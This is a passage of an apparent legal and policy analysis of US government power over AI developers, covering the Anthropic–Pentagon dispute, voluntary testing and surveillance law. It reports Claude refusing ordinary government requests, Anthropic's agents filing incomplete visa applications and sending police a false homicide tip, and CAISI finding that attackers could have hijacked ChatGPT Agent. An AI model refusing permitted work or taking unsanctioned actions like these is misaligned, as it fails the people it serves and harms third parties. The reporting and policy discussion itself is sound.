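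If government officials wanted only new terms, they could say that they were ordering an existing product, because the model's weights and abilities would be the same. Judge Rita Lin's findings in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) support this description. She found that the limits on the model's use existed only in a contract, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used the model.

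Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of what it sells, and that it offers nobody a version without them. The regulations on priority orders support this argument, because they let a company reject such an order from a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". But the Commerce Department can override that exception. The government could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president set conditions.

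Bullock thinks neither side has a "slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language slightly favours the government. That seems right on the wording alone. But if the president can delete any contractual term by calling the deletion a condition of allocation, he can rewrite almost any commercial agreement that touches on defence. Judges may hesitate to read so large a power into a phrase that presidents have hardly used in seventy years. Under the *major questions doctrine*, courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive a power of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had just used this doctrine to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

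### A retrained model

Deleting the contractual limits might not satisfy the Pentagon, because training can also make a model refuse requests. To remove those refusals, Anthropic would have to retrain the model, and a court would be more likely to see the result as a new product.

The act does not clearly let officials order a product that a company doesn't make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security think it gives officials that power. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have had to grant it plainly. By default, the regulations also let a company refuse an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". The government's best textual argument is that the act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item, which could cover retraining a model.

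The nearest precedent is from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI asked courts to make Apple help it get into locked iPhones, in one case by writing new software. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the government sought a power Congress had chosen not to give it. The Defense Production Act would give officials a stronger legal basis because it does authorise compulsion. Even so, a court that accepted a demand for new contract terms could easily reject an order to retrain a model.

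Such an order would also be hard to enforce. A judge can tell whether a company has delivered a thousand trucks, but it is much less clear how they would decide whether reluctant engineers had tried hard enough to remove a model's refusals without damaging its other abilities. The engineers could also resign.

### Youngstown, compelled speech and compensation

The leading case on presidential power over private industry, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, arose during the Korean War, as did the Defense Production Act. In April 1952 steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them running. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so. The act then included a power to requisition property, but the government had not followed the required procedures, which it considered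 too slow. Congress let that power lapse in 1953, and the act now has no provision for seizing a company or its model weights outright.

Justice Robert Jackson wrote in *Youngstown* that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he acts against its will. Later courts have adopted this test. This test would not help a developer much against an order that the act plainly covers. But if the act doesn't cover retraining, the president could not order it by relying on his role as commander-in-chief. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Youngstown*, when Truman made it during the Korean War.

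A developer could also argue that an order to retrain its model would force it to speak. The First Amendment generally prevents the government from making people express views they reject. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a web designer to create wedding sites for same-sex couples. If a company's choices about how its model answers are editorial choices, an order to train the model to help with mass surveillance looks like the same kind of compulsion. But the court has not decided whether those choices are editorial. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far this extends.

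The free-speech argument is weaker against an order that only deletes contractual limits. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools objected to a law that cut off federal money if they didn't give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Supreme Court held that the law regulated what the schools did and left them free to criticise the military. The Pentagon could make the same argument about Anthropic, which could still publish its objections while the military used Claude.

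The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of just compensation would do little to help a developer challenge a rated order, because the developer would normally be paid a contract price anyway. A developer would have a stronger case if officials forced it to hand over its weights, because the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). But even if it won, it would usually get money rather than its secret back, and a leading model's weights have no obvious market price. Customers who lost service would probably get nothing. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Court denied compensation to a buyer whose contract became worthless when the government requisitioned a steelmaker's whole output.

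### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work that refused fewer requests. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's two limits applied throughout this period, and nobody at the Pentagon had described them as a security risk.

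In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's AI contracts within 180 days.

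Amodei argued by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought that existing law was not written with AI's ability to reveal so much about Americans in mind, and that Claude might collect more information about them than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

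Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but he would not give a supplier a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the model without restrictions. Rozenshtein found it hard to see how a company could both endanger the military's supply chain and be so essential that the government must compel its help.

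Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He also told every company that does business with the military to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, including non-defence work.

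The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, and the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs soon followed with cancellations or suspensions. Hegseth signed two formal designations dated 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of them on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract and written, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

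### Two statutes for excluding a supplier

Congress wrote both laws Hegseth used because it worried about hidden threats in computer equipment and software. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code dates from legislation of 2010 and 2011 and covers the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons and command. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies across federal procurement. Before Anthropic's case, Lawfare knew of only one publicly reported use of either law, in September 2025.

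The two laws define the danger differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 refers to "any person" and includes someone who might "otherwise manipulate" the product. Both require the secretary to find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

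Neither law covers a contractor's unrelated business, so a company that builds fighter jets for the Pentagon might have to keep Claude out of that work but could still use it to write advertisements for its civilian aircraft.

Congress also sent disputes under the two laws to different courts, as Mondaq explains. A challenge under section 4713 goes straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, while a company can challenge a section 3252 designation in an ordinary trial court. Anthropic therefore sued in both Washington and San Francisco on 9 March.

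### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic did better in San Francisco, where Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and on 27 August ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government.

The government's justification for all three consisted of a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had made their announcements. Michael claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. Anthropic's evidence showed that it couldn't do either. Once the military has a model, the company can't change it, shut it down or read the users' prompts. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before use.

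By August the government had largely abandoned the claim about backdoor access, conceding that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings users can't inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic because of the company's hostility in the press. Lin thought the officials' behaviour contradicted this. Hegseth had recently suggested that Anthropic was essential to national security, Michael had kept negotiating after calling the company hostile, and agencies were discussing how to use Mythos.

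Lin also found that section 3252 did not cover a supplier that openly insisted on limits in its contract, and that Hegseth had no statutory authority for what she called a secondary boycott by contractors. The government admitted to procedural errors in the designation. She held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to a chance to respond before the government damaged its reputation and business in this way. The company lost its claim that the government had breached the separation of powers and some claims against individual agencies.

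Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, still thought she had asked too much of the government. His *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an important supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to cancel a contract or pick another model, but a much weaker reason to bar a contractor from using Claude in its civilian business.

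### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Washington judges had deferred more to the government from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. They weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned at the May hearing whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

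On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Katsas, who wrote the opinion, concluded that when Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, it "manipulates" the product's design and operation in the ordinary sense of the word. Anthropic argued that "sabotage" and "maliciously" elsewhere in the definition showed that Congress was concerned with bad motives. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Katsas rejected this because people can manipulate something without ill intent. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the law applied to what Anthropic did regardless of its motives.

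Katsas then found enough evidence of a risk. Claude had more than once refused requests from government users, and the two sides had argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Some of the refusals involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Katsas accepted Hegseth's warning that a model with too many restrictions might stop unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

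A refusal during an operation would be a serious problem, but there was little evidence that Anthropic would cause one. Lin examined a 2025 incident in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. She also found that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that he had no objection to Claude's use in the overseas operation.

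In the Washington case, too, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The Pentagon's testing of new versions would reduce that risk, although no test can cover every request a soldier might make.

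Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company favoured more AI regulation. Hegseth had declared an urgent national security interest and made the designation effective immediately. The judges thought that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the designation. But Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it did not receive the full determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

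Henderson thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant. Her reading has the advantage of keeping the law focused on the kind of threat that led Congress to pass it. On the majority's reading, almost any AI developer could qualify as a risk, because nearly all of them train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon would still have to show that an exclusion was necessary and that nothing milder would work, but judges who defer to the military on the risk will probably defer on those points too.

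The wording of the 2018 law gives the majority some support. Congress could have copied the older law's references to an adversary and to subversion, but it chose broader terms. The 2018 law's list of dangers also includes extracting data, which a supplier could do without malice. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the judges relied on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

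### How both rulings can stand

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Section 4713 designation |
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Does openly limiting a model's use or abilities count? | No | Yes, if it could disrupt military use |
| Why officials acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential term |
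| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic needed a hearing beforehand | Yes |
| Winner | Anthropic, on nearly all claims | Pentagon, 2–1 |

MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported that the government had argued the two designations were separate actions under different laws. The D.C. Circuit agreed that it could uphold one without disturbing the other. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the court's majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive.

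This explains the different readings of the statutes, but the free-speech findings are harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same failed negotiation. Lin thought he wanted to make an example of a critic, while Katsas thought he wanted a contractual term. They may have disagreed because Lin was also judging Trump's ban and the order to contractors, which went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to protect its own systems. But she found retaliation in the narrower designation as well. Neither court has authority over the other, so the disagreement can continue unless a higher court resolves it.

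For now the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. It can't enforce the wider boycott, and other federal agencies can still use Anthropic's products. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. A contractor that does both military and civilian work may find it simpler to avoid Claude altogether than to use it only for civilian work, so the lawful ban on defence use could have some of the effects of the unlawful wider boycott.

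On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that a panel's deference to the president may not last.

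### The Nvidia discussions

In November 2026 Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, considered whether they could use the Defense Production Act to press Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to a Washington Post account relayed in Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law*. This use would have been even further from the act's original purpose. Huang had resigned over a personal scandal. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers use, and the Pentagon regards its chips as vital to national security.

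The act doesn't let a president choose a company's chief executive. One of the Post's three unnamed sources said officials could instead have made Nvidia move more of its production to military projects. Priority orders, the obvious way to do this, would have left Nvidia with fewer chips to sell commercially, hurting its profits and share price. AI developers waiting for those chips would have suffered too, though they had no part in the dispute.

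The board reinstated Huang on 23 November. Trump had publicly called for his return and confirmed that he had phoned into a board meeting to press for it, so the directors knew what the government wanted without any formal order.

If officials had gone ahead, Nvidia could have argued that they were using military orders as a pretext. The act covers contracts that promote national defence, which would be hard to show for chips the military didn't need. Lin's ruling suggests that a judge might use officials' public statements as evidence of their real motive, but given the D.C. Circuit's deference, Nvidia could not rely on that, especially if the Pentagon could find a plausible use for the chips.

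## Voluntary testing and informal pressure in the United States

No federal law clearly lets the US government require companies to submit new AI models for testing before release. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reviews the statutes most likely to grant that power, including the Defense Production Act, and finds no secure basis for compulsory review. Officials still get a good deal of access by asking, because companies have many reasons to stay on good terms with them.

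| Arrangement | What the government gets | When | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department testing agreements (from 2024) | Models to test | Before and after release | No penalty |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Models with strong hacking abilities, and a say in who else gets them early | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | No penalty, and no new power to block the release |
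| National security memorandum of June 2026 | Joint testing and shared intelligence on threats | Programme due by October 2026 | Agencies may drop contractors that repeatedly act against its policy |
| White House Accord of 29 September 2026 | Promises of internal controls and outside audits, but no models | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 | No penalty |
| Super Intelligence Force (from 4 October 2026) | Reports of incidents | Promptly after an incident | Unspecified, but its leaders hold other powers |

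### Early access to models

The Commerce Department tests models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the centre's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to their major new models before and after release. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used the flaws to control the systems the agent was working on. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The company gained as much from that test as the government did, which helps explain why it agreed to testing.

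Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the intelligence agencies a role. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together. Those partners may get the model before the public does, so officials could have it for longer than 30 days before its general release.

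The NSA has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. The order provides for limits on how the government uses a model and for protection of the developer's secrets. But it gives developers no rights enforceable in court, so a cautious company would want those limits in a signed agreement.

The White House had planned to sign the executive order at a ceremony on 21 May but postponed it over fears that the order would make American companies less competitive. It then cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Some officials had compared the scheme to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Both the draft and the final order ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

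That assurance covers only the new testing scheme. The order leaves every agency's existing powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic.

### Why developers agree

Government contracts are an obvious reason. The June memorandum aims to speed up military and intelligence use of AI and to protect models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* reports that agencies may end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy. Agencies also had 120 days to change their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt advanced models from several suppliers, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. An agency with several suppliers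 can more easily drop one that resists.

Developers also want classified information. An intelligence agency may know that foreign spies are inside a company's network before the company does. The memorandum directed agencies to create a partnership programme with developers by October. Agencies and developers would share such warnings and work together to find weaknesses in models by attacking them. In July the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a joint effort with industry to find and patch software flaws faster. A company that stayed outside these programmes could hear about some dangers later than its competitors.

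Data centres need permits, as do the power plants and transmission lines that supply them. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centres and to make federal land available. A company waiting for approval of a multibillion-dollar site has good reason to avoid upsetting officials, though there is no public evidence that they have traded a permit for access to a model.

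Some companies may also agree to testing to avoid something worse. Ball and Frazier argue that developers should prefer a short, fixed testing period to compulsory review. They add that a company would face terrible publicity if it skipped federal testing and criminals then used its model. In 2026 the export order and the threat to use the Defense Production Act gave developers more reason to cooperate. But cooperation did not protect Anthropic, since the government restricted Fable 5 after helping to test it.

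### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the four layers of checks they promised. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, for example to make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor would do the same, and independent directors would review the audits and make the company fix any problems.

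Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The companies hire their own auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors, though her firm sells AI assessments, so she has an interest in the answer. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks the accord is weaker than the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden. Those included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*.

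Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would lead it with FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. The four report to Trump and his chief of staff.

The Force has no statutory powers of its own, but its leaders have many through their other government posts. Ferguson's agency is investigating several AI companies and can compel documents and testimony. Michael had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and Kupor's office had blocked Claude. A developer that gets a request from these men will probably consider their other powers when deciding how to respond.

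The Force's leaders made their first demand before it had held a formal meeting. Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The Force told AI companies to report and fix such incidents, and its leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). When Anthropic disclosed that its agents had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, the White House said notification was "not optional".

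Congress has passed no general AI law that makes testing compulsory. On 17 October Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests officials knew they did not yet have a clear rule.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until mid-February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force had asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of models. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks. In November the Justice Department created a separate task force to protect American AI from foreign actors and fraudsters.

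On 3 December officials met the six companies and agreed dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their independent directors meet by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reported that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

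The deadlines will make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised. Judging how well it has done so will be harder. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reported that the companies and officials have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover. By early December there was no sign of a penalty for missing a deadline.

### When a request becomes a threat

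Officials may try to persuade a company, even forcefully. The First Amendment forbids them to threaten it in order to suppress speech.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban anything, but it thanked distributors in advance for their "cooperation" and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited the distributors. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and the publishers sued. The Supreme Court held that the commission was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

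In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had told insurers she would go easier on unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed. It asked whether someone could reasonably understand her conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's words and tone, her power over the listener, any mention of consequences, and how the listener understood the message. An appeals court later held that Vullo was personally immune from damages, so a plaintiff who proves this kind of coercion may still not receive any money.

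Two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had pressed social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic and elections. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs had no standing, because they had not shown that the officials caused the removals they complained about or would probably cause more. The companies had their own reasons to moderate posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure. The court did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

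### A request to delay a release

Suppose a developer gives the NSA a model three weeks before launch. Testers find that it can break into hospital networks, and an official asks the company to wait another month while hospitals patch their systems.

An official who explains the finding and leaves the decision to the company is using persuasion. The situation becomes much more like *Vullo* if he adds that the Pentagon will consider the company's answer when deciding whether to renew its contract. He might have the same effect without mentioning the contract, particularly if he makes the renewal decision.

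A warning to a company that the Commerce Department may require an export licence is harder to classify. If the department has that power and the danger is real, a judge may treat the warning as fair notice of a lawful step. The company would have a much stronger claim if it could show that the officials' real aim was to punish it for criticising the government, as Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon.

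The company would first have to persuade the court that releasing a model is a form of speech, a question courts have not settled. Without a free-speech claim, it could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but that law generally lets courts review only final agency decisions, and a phone call asking for a favour rarely counts as one. A month's delay would also probably end before the judge ruled.

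Customers waiting for the model would have even more trouble suing. After *Murthy*, they would need to show that the government caused the delay, which is difficult because developers sometimes hold back models voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The company is in the best position to sue, but it also needs the government's goodwill.

### Shares in exchange for money already promised

The government can also gain influence over a company by becoming a shareholder. In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past investments in China. Tan then met Trump at the White House, and about two weeks after the demand Intel agreed to sell the government a 9.9 per cent stake. The government paid with $8.9 billion in grants that it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out.

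The US government's stake in Intel gives officials little formal control. The government has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. But it can buy another five per cent at a fixed price if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories, which makes that choice more expensive for the other shareholders. Intel also warned investors that the government's stake could hurt its sales abroad.

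Officials had unusual leverage over Intel because it was waiting for public money. The leading AI developers rely mainly on private investors and customers, so the government would have to offer them something else, such as contracts or help with power supplies. A government stake like the one in Intel could make officials' requests harder to refuse, though it would not entitle them to test a model or delay its release. A company that agreed to sell the stake would have little reason to challenge the sale in court.

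### Speed and accountability

Voluntary access has advantages. The June order gave agencies 60 days to design a testing scheme, whereas the Biden administration never finished its reporting rule. The NSA can change its threshold as models improve, without waiting for Congress. Engineers may also be more open with testers who are helping them than with inspectors who might fine them.

Speed is less useful if a company can withdraw when testing becomes expensive. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law". A developer will readily fix a flaw that might embarrass it, but may be less willing to postpone a profitable launch over a danger that its own staff consider remote.

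Informal pressure is also hard for outsiders to check. The NSA's threshold is classified, and officials don't have to publish their requests or treat companies alike. Congress and the courts may never learn why a company delayed a model. Critics say that voluntary arrangements bind no one and that they let officials bully companies. Both criticisms can be right, because the written promises are weak and the officials asking for cooperation are powerful.

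According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards. He knows this model because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a private body that regulates stockbrokers. That body can fine brokers or expel them from the business because Congress requires most of them to join. Without such a law, an AI equivalent could expel a developer, but the developer could keep training and selling models.

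## What US surveillance law can reach inside an AI company

Investigators can get the messages of an AI developer's staff from an email company, and the developer may not know what officials have seen, as it would if it had given the government a model to test. Investigators can also get customers' conversations from the developer itself. The powers they can use depend on whose data they want, where that person is, and whether they are investigating a crime or gathering intelligence.

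| Route | What officials must show | Who approves | What the company must do | May it tell the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 directive | The target is a foreigner abroad who probably has foreign intelligence | A secret court approves yearly rules, and analysts choose the targets | Hand over the target's communications | No |
| Individual FISA order | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | The Attorney General, then a judge of the same court | Help with the surveillance or search | No |
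| Executive Order 12333 | An intelligence need | The agency, or the Attorney General for American targets | Nothing, as the agency collects the data itself | It usually doesn't know |
| National security letter | Relevance to a national security investigation | A senior FBI official | Hand over account records, but not messages | Not if the FBI certifies that this would cause harm |
| Stored Communications Act warrant | Probable cause that the account holds evidence of a crime | A judge | Hand over messages and records | Yes, unless a judge forbids it |
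| All Writs Act order | A need for help in carrying out another order | A judge | Give reasonable technical help | Yes, unless a judge forbids it |
| Purchase | Nothing to a court | The agency | Nothing, as a data broker sells the data | It usually doesn't know |

### Collecting foreign intelligence

In 2008 Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant for each person. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes the process. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a certification describing what they want to collect and their rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data.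 If the court approves, the government can send directives to communications providers for up to a year. An analyst picks a target and an identifier, such as an email address, without a judge reviewing the individual target, and the provider hands over the communications linked to that identifier.

The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024. The court has approved four subjects for collection: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drugs. AI is not among them, but an agency interested in a Chinese laboratory could probably use the foreign government category, especially if the laboratory worked with the state.

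Section 702 does not allow an agency to target anyone inside the United States, or a "US person" anywhere. US persons include citizens, lawful permanent residents and most companies incorporated in the country, so OpenAI and Anthropic are US persons.

Officials need an individual FISA order for these targets. The Attorney General must approve the application, and a judge must then find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the account or place officials want to monitor. Only the government appears before the judge. These orders covered 606 targets in 2025, of whom 49 were US persons. The court sometimes refuses applications. In January 2025, it turned down one from the FBI because the bureau had not shown that a foreign power or its agent was using each place it wanted to monitor.

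FISA also used to give investigators broad access to business records, but Congress let that power expire in March 2020. For most new investigations, the remaining version covers only transport companies, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of the collection that FISA doesn't cover, mostly abroad. It doesn't let agencies compel a company, so they tap cables or enter foreign networks themselves, without asking a court. In 2013 the Washington Post reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had been copying data as it passed between Google's and Yahoo's overseas data centres. Both companies then encrypted those links. A developer that moves model weights between continents needs to encrypt its links too.

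The order protects Americans abroad by requiring the Attorney General to find probable cause that the target is an agent of a foreign power. From 2008, Section 704 of FISA also required a court order, but it expired with Section 702 in June 2026. Existing Section 704 orders could last no more than 90 days. The Attorney General's approval now seems to be the main protection left for an American researcher whom the NSA targets overseas.

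### Why a data centre may have to help

Only an "electronic communication service provider" has to obey a Section 702 directive. The definition has long included telephone and email companies, and services that store or process data for the public. An AI developer with a public chatbot probably falls into the last group. A company that only owns the building and keeps the servers running had a better argument that the definition did not cover it. In 2022 the surveillance court accepted such an argument from a company whose name remains secret, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The New York Times later reported that the company was a data centre.

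Congress responded in April 2024 by adding any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. The new wording doesn't require access to the messages themselves, so a landlord that can enter the server room has enough access. Congress exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants, but not data centres.

Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, a critic of the programme, told Congress that the government could now compel help from a "dizzying range" of companies. The Justice Department promised in 2024 to use the new wording only for the type of provider in the court case. Congress did not write that promise into the law, so a later Attorney General could abandon it.

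The 2024 change matters to AI developers because they rent much of their computing power in other companies' buildings. But it only widened the list of companies that must help, and did not let agencies target Americans. Officials could use a directive to demand access to machines that a foreign customer was renting in a data centre, but not to make the data centre copy an American developer's servers. If the foreign customer had encrypted the data and kept the key, the data centre could hand over only unreadable files.

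### Letters, warrants and orders to help

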